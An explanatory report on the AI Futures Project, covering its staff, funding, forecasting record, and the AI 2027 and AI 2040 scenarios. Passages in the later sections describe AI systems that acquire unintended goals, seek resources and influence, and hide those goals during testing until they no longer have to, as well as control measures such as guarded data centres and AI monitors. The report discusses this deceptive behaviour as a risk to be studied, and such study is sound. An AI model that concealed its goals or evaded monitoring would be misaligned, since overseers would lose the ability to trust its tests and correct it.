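# The people of the AI Futures Project and what each contributes

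## Who works at the AI Futures Project, and how has the team changed?

The AI Futures Project is a small 501(c)(3) nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and recommends what governments should do about it. It was formerly called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 4 December 2026, its staff page listed seven people.

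The group's work often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task, and also faster and cheaper.

The group's first major release, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was a scenario forecast, a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, written to test whether its parts fit together. In the story, AI companies automate their own research in 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading company slows down. The AI Futures Model, online since December 2025, is an interactive numerical model of when AI will take over AI research and what follows. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, mainly recommends an international deal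 that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

Outsiders often credit all of this to Kokotajlo. When the AI Futures Model first went online, its front page showed the estimates of its first author, Eli Lifland. Journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's, even though a label beside the graphs named Lifland. Lifland told the story in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. The group decided to display Kokotajlo's numbers instead to avoid the confusion.

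### Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI

Kokotajlo has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Notre Dame and a master's from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In August 2021 he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a sketch of the next five years of AI. Much of his reputation as a forecaster comes from that post, in which he also promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him the following year, and he worked there on governance and scenario planning. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the OpenAI job limited how far Kokotajlo could speculate in public, and the sequel did not appear.

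Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. On his page at the discussion site LessWrong, which Gizmodo quoted, he attributed his decision to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a Senate subcommittee the same reason and added that he had wanted to speak more freely about the industry. Fortune (2024) described his exit as one of a series of departures by safety researchers that spring. Alexander dates his departure to the middle of 2024, which is closer to the press coverage than to the resignation.

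Most of that coverage concerned the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. A Vox reporter saw it, and Willison reproduces the key passage of her article. The agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign could lose all the equity they had earned. Kokotajlo declined, with about 85% of his family's net worth at stake. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that OpenAI's chief executive said the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then announced that it would release former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

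The two accounts are compatible. A threat can keep people quiet without anyone carrying it out, and Kokotajlo could not have known in April that OpenAI would retreat in May. His refusal may be good evidence of sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether his dates for AGI are right.

### When the organisation began, and who founded it

The AI Futures Project was formed in 2024, though some accounts say 2025. Its first tax return, which Siviq has put online, covers 2024 and gives that as the year of formation. An early version of its home page, from before the first scenario came out, lists an article on transparency that Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball published in *Time* in October 2024. The later date probably comes from the launch of AI 2027 in April 2025, when the group was still introducing itself as new.

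Sources differ on who founded the project. Alexander names only Kokotajlo, while Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also counts Lifland and Thomas Larsen as co-founders. The project's own staff pages list no one as a founder.

The scenario is older than the organisation, which is part of why it is hard to say who the founders are. By Lifland's account, he wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". He would have started it during Kokotajlo's last months at OpenAI. Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and Alexander, who dates the project to that summer, began volunteering in October. Kokotajlo set up the organisation, but Lifland drafted the scenario that made it well known. Whether that makes Lifland a co-founder depends on how one uses the word, and can't be settled from the public documents.

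The 2024 return lists five officers: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Romeo Dean and Jonas Vollmer. It gives average weekly hours of ten for Kokotajlo and Vollmer and five for the other three, but Lifland describes himself, Kokotajlo and Larsen as full-time on AI 2027. The averages may be low only because the organisation existed for part of the year. It is also unclear who was on the board, because the group reported five voting members but marked only Kokotajlo as a director.

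### The staff from 2025 to 2026

Those five officers were also the team on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page for AI 2027, and the same five were still on its staff page in February 2026. By September 2026, its home page listed a "core team" of seven, without titles. The December staff page also lists seven people, but the group is slightly different.

| Name | AI 2027 team page, and staff page of February 2026 | Home page, September 2026 | Staff page, 4 December 2026 | Speciality |
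|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive Director | Core team | Executive Director | Oversees the work |
| Eli Lifland | Researcher | Core team | Research Lead | Forecasting AI capabilities |
| Thomas Larsen | Researcher | Core team | Research Lead | Goals and effects of AI agents; later, lead author of AI 2040 |
| Romeo Dean | Researcher | Core team | Researcher | AI chip production and use; governance of computing power |
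| Jonas Vollmer | COO | – | – | Communications and operations |
| Lauren Mangla | – | Core team | Managing Director | Communications, media, hiring, tabletop exercises |
| Nicole Sanna | – | Core team | Chief of Staff | Operations |
| Miles Kodama | – | Core team | – | None given |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | Researcher | Forecasting AI capabilities |

(A tabletop exercise is a role-playing simulation in which participants act as governments, companies and AIs in an unfolding crisis.)

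A dash in the table means only that the name is missing from that page, not that the person had left or had yet to join. Halstead co-authored the AI Futures Model's December 2025 release and AI 2040 in July 2026, yet his name is on neither the February page nor the September one. The pages therefore don't show whether Vollmer or Kodama has stopped working with the group, or when.

The four people who wrote the content of AI 2027 appear on all of the pages. The main change is in operations, which had one post in early 2026 and two by December. Some supporters had wanted hires outside research. Vollmer appealed for money in 2025 in *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*. Austin Chen, who approved the appeal for the charitable funding site Manifund, commented that the core team already had plenty of researchers and might do better to add people who could produce content for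 a wide audience. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave $5,000, said he would be much more optimistic about the group's influence on policy if it hired someone with substantial lobbying experience. Mangla's job partly fits Chen's suggestion. Larsen, who founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy before he joined, is the closest match on the December page to the hire Nanda described.

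### Who signed the two scenarios

The order of authors changed a good deal between the two scenarios.

| Position | AI 2027 (April 2025) | AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen |
| 2 | Scott Alexander | Romeo Dean |
| 3 | Thomas Larsen | Brendan Halstead |
| 4 | Eli Lifland | Eli Lifland |
| 5 | Romeo Dean | Ryan Greenblatt |
| 6 | – | Daniel Kokotajlo |

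The order of names on AI 2027 is a poor measure of who did the work. The pre-launch home page listed Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, in that order. By publication, Alexander was second and Lifland fourth. But Lifland says Alexander spent substantially less time on the scenario than any of the others, and Alexander disclaims credit for the forecast. He rewrote the drafts so that people would want to read them, which Lifland thinks was probably a very large reason for the scenario's success.

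According to Lifland, Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level plot. Lifland, Larsen and Kokotajlo all worked on every part of the story. Towards the end, Lifland concentrated on forecasting when each milestone would arrive (timelines) and how fast AI would then speed up its own development (takeoff). Larsen did much of the late drafting. Dean, who worked part-time for most of the project, produced the forecasts of computing power and security.

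Others contributed without being listed as authors. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast, and the forecasting company FutureSearch supplied independent estimates. Vollmer gave feedback and helped run the tabletop exercises. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure designed and built the website.

Larsen's first place on AI 2040 is easier to interpret, because the staff page calls him the lead author. Kokotajlo moved from first place to last. In many sciences the last author is the senior person who supervised the work, which would suit an executive director, but the group has not explained its convention. Alexander is not an author this time. Greenblatt is on none of the staff lists, though he was among the many people thanked for comments on AI 2027.

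The change of lead author came with a change of purpose. AI 2027 says that it makes no recommendations and that its goal is predictive accuracy. AI 2040 presents the deal between governments as advice, and only the effects that follow from it as prediction. The pre-launch home page had already promised policy recommendations, and Vollmer's 2025 appeal described a plan for a new ending in which the American government responds wisely, with a "playbook" to go with it. A good forecasting record supports AI 2040 less directly than it supports AI 2027, because past forecasts of AI progress give limited help in judging whether governments ought to sign such a deal or could enforce it.

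### Funding

In 2024 the organisation received $760,281, nearly all of it from donations, with $2,400 from a scenario workshop. It spent $226,188, mostly on pay and benefits, and ended the year with $534,093.

The next year, Vollmer asked for much more, between $1.9 million and $4.7 million, to fund the group through the end of 2026. The amount depended on whether the group made no job offers or as many as five. Small donors on Manifund gave $35,600. In September 2025, Vollmer reported on Manifund that the group had also received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. These two sums total $4.49 million, close to the top of the range and about six times the group's 2024 income.

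The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a total of $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, the largest amount for any organisation in the published table and about 6% of the round. The total includes a $500,000 pledge to match gifts from other donors and an earlier advance of $95,000. Without these, it is $1.44 million, which agrees with the figure given above.

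The money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator. Software turned these inputs into grants, which he could adjust.

None of the group's disclosed funding comes from AI companies, which matters because the group criticises them. It is less independent of the AI safety movement. The round that funded the group also supported Lightcone, which built the AI 2027 website; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen used to work; Sage, which Lifland co-founded; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Dean and Halstead held fellowships. Two of the round's evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Zvi Mowshowitz, had commented on drafts of AI 2027. None of this is improper,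 and there is no sign that a donor influenced a forecast. But the group's funders, early readers and former employers overlap heavily, so their approval is weaker evidence of quality than approval from strangers would be.

By December 2026 the staff page listed the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor" as the main sources of funding, alongside smaller gifts and grants. It does not name the donor or give amounts, so the $4.49 million of September 2025 remains the most recent public figure for what the group has raised.

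## Who makes the forecasts of AI progress, and how accurate have they been?

Eli Lifland leads the project's numerical forecasting, and his record is easier to check than anyone else's there. He belonged to Samotsvety, a small forecasting team that won the team contest in 2020 and 2021 on the website now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. He also co-created TextAttack, a Python toolkit for adversarial examples in text (small edits that fool a language model), and later worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant. He still advises Sage, which builds the AI Village, where AI agents work on open-ended goals in public.

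His personal ranking comes from the same website, where the questions are about technology and international affairs and mostly look months rather than decades ahead. He was first on its all-time leaderboard when AI 2027 came out, and the AI Futures Project's staff page now lists him as second.

The ranking uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, added up over the possible answers, so zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a law will pass by December, while the typical participant gives 60%. If the law passes, the forecaster scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the typical participant 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the forecaster is 0.24 ahead. If it doesn't, the scores are 1.28 and 0.72, and the forecaster is 0.56 behind. On average, the forecaster beats the typical participant by 0.08 per question if such laws really pass 80% of the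 time, but trails by 0.08 if they pass 60% of the time.

The leaderboard adds up these differences, so ranking high requires answering many questions accurately. Lifland may have dropped from first to second only because someone else answered more questions.

This skill may not carry over to forecasting AGI. On short-term questions, forecasters can look up how often similar things have happened, and they soon find out whether their methods work. AGI would arrive only once, people disagree about what would count, and nobody has yet been scored on predicting it.

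Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that belongs to Sage, asked people to predict AI progress to the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to write up the 421 responses. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year gave little indication of whose long-range dates to believe.

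According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt came second of 413 entries in 2025. That is an excellent result, but Greenblatt is an outside co-author of AI 2040, not a member of staff. Epoch AI's main text cites Lifland as a commentator on the results but gives no score for him.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside research had talked to an AI. It described each year from 2022 to 2026, without probabilities. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025 that it read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the period.

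Alexander lists three errors in the essay. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would succeed at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

When Alexander wrote, much of 2025 and all of 2026 had yet to happen. Mowshowitz has since called the essay "remarkably similar to what 2026 looks like", though he did not grade its predictions one by one. In the entry for 2026, AI assistants finally fulfill their potential, which fits the boom in coding agents.

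The accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is impressive, but it can't be scored as Lifland's forecasts can. The essay gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident he was in each prediction. Many people made predictions about AI that year, and readers tend to remember the ones that came true. The essay also mostly extended existing trends, whereas AI 2027 predicts a sharp break from them once AI automates its own research.

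### The timelines forecast behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, but faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project credits the separate FutureSearch estimates to Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge.

One of the forecast's two methods used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of coding task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The forecasters estimated the current horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and how long each doubling takes. They allowed for AI speeding up research along the way, then repeated the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a spread of dates. For the other method, they estimated when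 AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the ways real work is harder.

As a rough example of the first method, going from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings, or about 42 months at four and a half months per doubling. But the forecasters also gave a lot of weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which cuts the total to about 28 months.

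In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this version. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). The horizon then becomes infinite however low it started, so even an AI that could manage only a few seconds of work today would become a superhuman coder within four years. titotal also found that the model's curve, run backwards, did not match METR's past data, and that a graph the team had shared did not match the model.

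Lifland defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on its time horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point. This is a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the forecast dates depend on both. He accepted some of the other criticisms and agreed to change the write-up.

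Lifland had not fully trusted the model. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He explained this in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, and added that 2030 now looked closer to right. This reflects well on his judgement, but it also means that his date was based only partly on the published calculation.

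### How AI 2027 has compared with reality

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
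| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the individual predictions gives a more favorable 75%.

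METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would think it had failed, although the model behind it predicted the pace of growth almost exactly.

A critic at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that an overall average hides the most important prediction, which is how much AI speeds up its own development. By the team's estimate, that speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The team replied that the shortfall came mainly from lowering its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. That explains the figure, but it also means the scenario started from a mistaken premise about the process that drives its second half.

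By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase came from new data, but the team also dropped the old benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the inaccurate one for SWE-bench. The new estimate is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier one.

These forecasters have predicted what AI can do better than how societies respond to it. The scenario's worst miss as of August was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team chose to measure it. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and there was no sign of that. Kokotajlo's essay was similarly wrong about propaganda, and participants in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about AI.

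### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced the 2025 method. Its lead authors are Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who is completing a mathematics degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The earlier work treated timelines and takeoff separately, while the new model simulates them as one process in which AI takes over coding, then judging which experiments are worth running ("research taste"), and each advance speeds up the next. It also allows for slower growth in computing power, which is Romeo Dean's subject.

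The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the model still used time horizons to forecast when this would happen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the weaknesses of that approach "huge". They could not tell what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagreed about how much the doublings would accelerate got vastly different dates. Their criticism comes close to conceding titotal's main point.

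They added two other ways of dating the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They gave uplift the most weight. In a simple version of the uplift estimate, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expected 20x for an Automated Coder, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, they would take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

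The formula is easier to follow than the old one, but the inputs are rough. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4x. Kokotajlo used his own judgement to pick 2x, which falls between them. All three methods gave him similar dates, and he took some confidence from that. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team conceded that its existing views might have unconsciously influenced those choices.

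### How the medians moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
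| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

When AI 2027 was published, the year in its title was earlier than the team's median forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year. His median was later than his mode because progress can be delayed by decades but can't arrive much earlier than the next year or two. Other members expected AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

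Forecast timelines lengthened over 2025 and shortened again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the shortening to faster growth in METR's time horizons and the success of coding agents. Kokotajlo was so impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

The members differ most on how late an Automated Coder could arrive. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of one by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070, and Halstead's were January 2027 and January 2050. Lifland pushed his forecast later to allow for shortages of training data and errors in the model. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70%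 to 60%. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### The update of November 2026

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

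The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would then have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). In a reconstruction of AI 2027, that happens around April 2027, so actual progress would now be five months ahead of the scenario on the prediction that had looked weakest in February.

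In August, the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong within three months of its last revision, and the team sided with METR.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's estimate. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that a public curve supports the 1.9x, though METR got anything from 1.1x to 2.9x under other assumptions. The 80% has much less public evidence behind it, because Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most informative.

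The team then tried several ways of estimating a date from the speed-up. When it kept only the model runs that matched METR's 1.7x, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff-reported uplift gave mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

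Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, like the team, has moved his dates and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. One of them, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, so it can't show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, where data may be much harder to collect. People who expect AGI late usually doubt that step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds about it.

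Kokotajlo discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Patel's podcast in late November. In the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo's own estimate, early in the transcript, is more cautious. He calls full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027", with 2028 and 2029 as real possibilities, and thinks progress will more likely than not speed up a great deal after that. Superintelligence in 2027 would require both steps within the year, and the chance of both can easily be less than half even if the chance of each is a little above half.

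Erdil disagreed mainly about the second step. He gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI would keep improving itself on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data for long enough to make many years of progress in a few months. He thought Kokotajlo would put the chance at over 50%.

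## What do Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean contribute on policy and computing power?

Romeo Dean works on chips, which are part of the reason Erdil doubts rapid self-improvement. Besides his policy fellowship, Dean helped lead Harvard's AI safety student group and graduated with a concurrent master's in computer science, specialising in security and hardware. Thomas Larsen, the lead author of AI 2040, works on what governments should do about AI.

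### Dean's forecast of computing power

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) measured the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. He estimated that the world had about 10 million units in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027.

That forecast combines two growth rates. Dean expected that each year a square centimetre of chip would do 1.35 times as much work, in line with past improvement, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly 2.25 times a year.

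He based the 1.65 on two limits on chip production, high-speed memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. He expected capacity for both to double each year, then divided that factor of two by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. Silicon wafers would not hold production back, since AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines in 2023 at TSMC, the main manufacturer.

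Next he estimated who would use the chips. OpenAI had about 460,000 units at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world total. Dean expected the leading company's share to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027, as investors backed a few developers and smaller users' shares shrank. With ten times as many chips in the world and up to four times the share, the leader would have as much as 40 times its earlier computing power.

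The last step was to divide the leader's chips among different kinds of work.

| Use of the leading company's computing power | 2024 | 2025 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |
| Running AIs that do research | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 2% | 4% |

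Dean called this division "a best guess not an informed forecast". Experiments jump because, in the AI 2027 scenario, once AIs do the research, ideas become plentiful and the chips to test them run short, so running more AI researchers would achieve little. In his detailed table, 6% of the computing power is still enough to run 600,000 copies of the AI at the end of 2027. His summary gives a larger figure, about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed.

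Dean's forecast of OpenAI's total has been accurate so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the company at 1.7 million units in 2025, and Dean's figures for the months around the end of that year imply about 1.6 million. He forecast that the leading company would spend $40 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI's president has since testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI also expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, close to Dean's figure for the end of that year.

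Dean's forecast of how companies would divide their chips has been less accurate. He expected the share used to serve customers to fall slightly in 2025, to 30%, but Epoch AI estimates that it rose to about half. The error matters because the AI 2027 scenario depends on companies shifting chips from customers to research, and OpenAI shifted them toward customers.

Dean's decision to start with factories rather than demand also looks sound. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that by May 2026 chip production was limiting how fast companies could add computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects how much computing power each region will have, draws heavily on Dean's work.

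Dean's security forecast for AI 2027 covers how well AI companies can protect their models from theft. In the story, Chinese spies steal one of the leading company's best models.

### Larsen and the goals of AI agents

Larsen did AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of superintelligence. He then founded the Center for AI Policy in Washington. In April 2024 the Center published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to get a federal permit.

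For AI 2027, Larsen focused on what AI agents would want and do. A supplement to AI 2027 describes several goals that training could give an AI. The AI might follow the company's written rules, or what the developers meant but failed to write down. It might instead want whatever earned it high scores in training, or things that help with almost any task, such as resources and influence. In the story, the most advanced AI ends up with goals that served it well in training and differ from the written rules.

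Developers may not notice that an AI has the wrong goals. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained that a capable AI might realise that revealing such goals would lead its developers to change it, and so behave well until it no longer had to. Ordinary testing would then give false reassurance. This is a reason for caution, but how strong a reason depends on how often training produces such goals, which nobody knows for AIs smarter than people.

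If developers can't trust the tests, they need time to find better ones, and a race between companies leaves them little. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough. Since AI 2027, Larsen has mainly worked on a plan for getting more time.

### What AI 2040: Plan A proposes

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Companies in both countries keep improving their AIs together until the mid-2030s, when the AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The companies then pause for several years while people and AIs work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend.

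Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan has four principles: buy time, publish all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. The plan includes the last principle because the world would keep adding chips during the deal. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster. The plan therefore calls for governments to be able to destroy the newer data centres if that happens, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".

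A 2025 proposal called Mutually Assured AI Malfunction had already put forward a closely similar idea. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's Alignment Forum post, a co-author of the proposal complained that the plan did not credit it, even though he had pointed this out before publication.

Parts of the plan match the other authors' specialities. During the pause, AIs work in guarded data centres with connections too slow to smuggle a model out, while AIs from other companies watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers call this approach "control" because it should prevent a disaster even if the AIs are hostile. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, the nonprofit best known for developing it. Brendan Halstead's forecasting is also relevant, because the plan depends on knowing how much a chip shortage would slow AI progress. Scott Alexander wrote some of the text, though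 less than for AI 2027.

### Finding 98.5% of the chips

Neither government would trust the other, so each would need to know where the other's chips were. Alexander explains how they would find out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments would first take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories can make. Next they would locate the existing ones. Most sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors would trace many of the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia. The governments would then move the chips to sites both could audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment needs another year or two of work.

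The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. It also assumes that a government would cheat as much as it could, so the plan has to work even if a secret project runs on the other 1.5%. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive military advantage.

A rough calculation shows why the answer is measured in decades. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes AI's self-improvement six times slower. Dean expected China to have about 12% of the world's 100 million units at the end of 2027, so the secret project, with 1.5% of China's share, would have 180,000. The leading American company would have about a hundred times as many. If each tenfold cut has the same effect, the secret project would be 36 times slower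 (6 × 6). AI 2027 allows about nine months to get from automated coding to superintelligence. At the secret project's pace, that would take 27 years. But the team's 80% range for the slowdown from a tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8 times, which would give 9 to 48 years.

The secret project could also go faster by stealing a model from the legal projects, training its own AI on the answers of their better models, or reading their published research. Larsen suggests encouraging methods that work only on very large numbers of chips, since a small project could not use them. He says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

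Smuggling makes the 98.5% harder to believe. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 units into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is more than three times the 180,000 in the calculation above. Many of those chips would be wearing out by 2029 if they last about four years, as Dean assumes, but smuggling has continued. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

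Sales records are of little use for finding smuggled chips. Inspectors could still notice the electricity a large data centre uses, so the estimate may hold for big sites. It is much less reliable for chips that a government has deliberately spread among small sites.

The missing chips are only one reason to finish within a decade or two. Alexander points out that arms-control agreements tend to break down, and that better chips and methods will eventually let a university-sized computer train a dangerous AI. Inspectors would then have too many places to search.

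### Whether the two governments would agree

The team spent a lot of its time on whether China would sign. Alexander says they think it might, because its leaders have similar worries about AI and because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But a tie means the United States gives up its lead. The scenario deals with this by assuming that American leaders make good decisions, while every other government acts in its own interest.

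Kokotajlo compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, when the two governments planned together every day while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. It is a fair example of cooperation without trust. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, whereas many politicians still don't accept that superintelligence is a threat.

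The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

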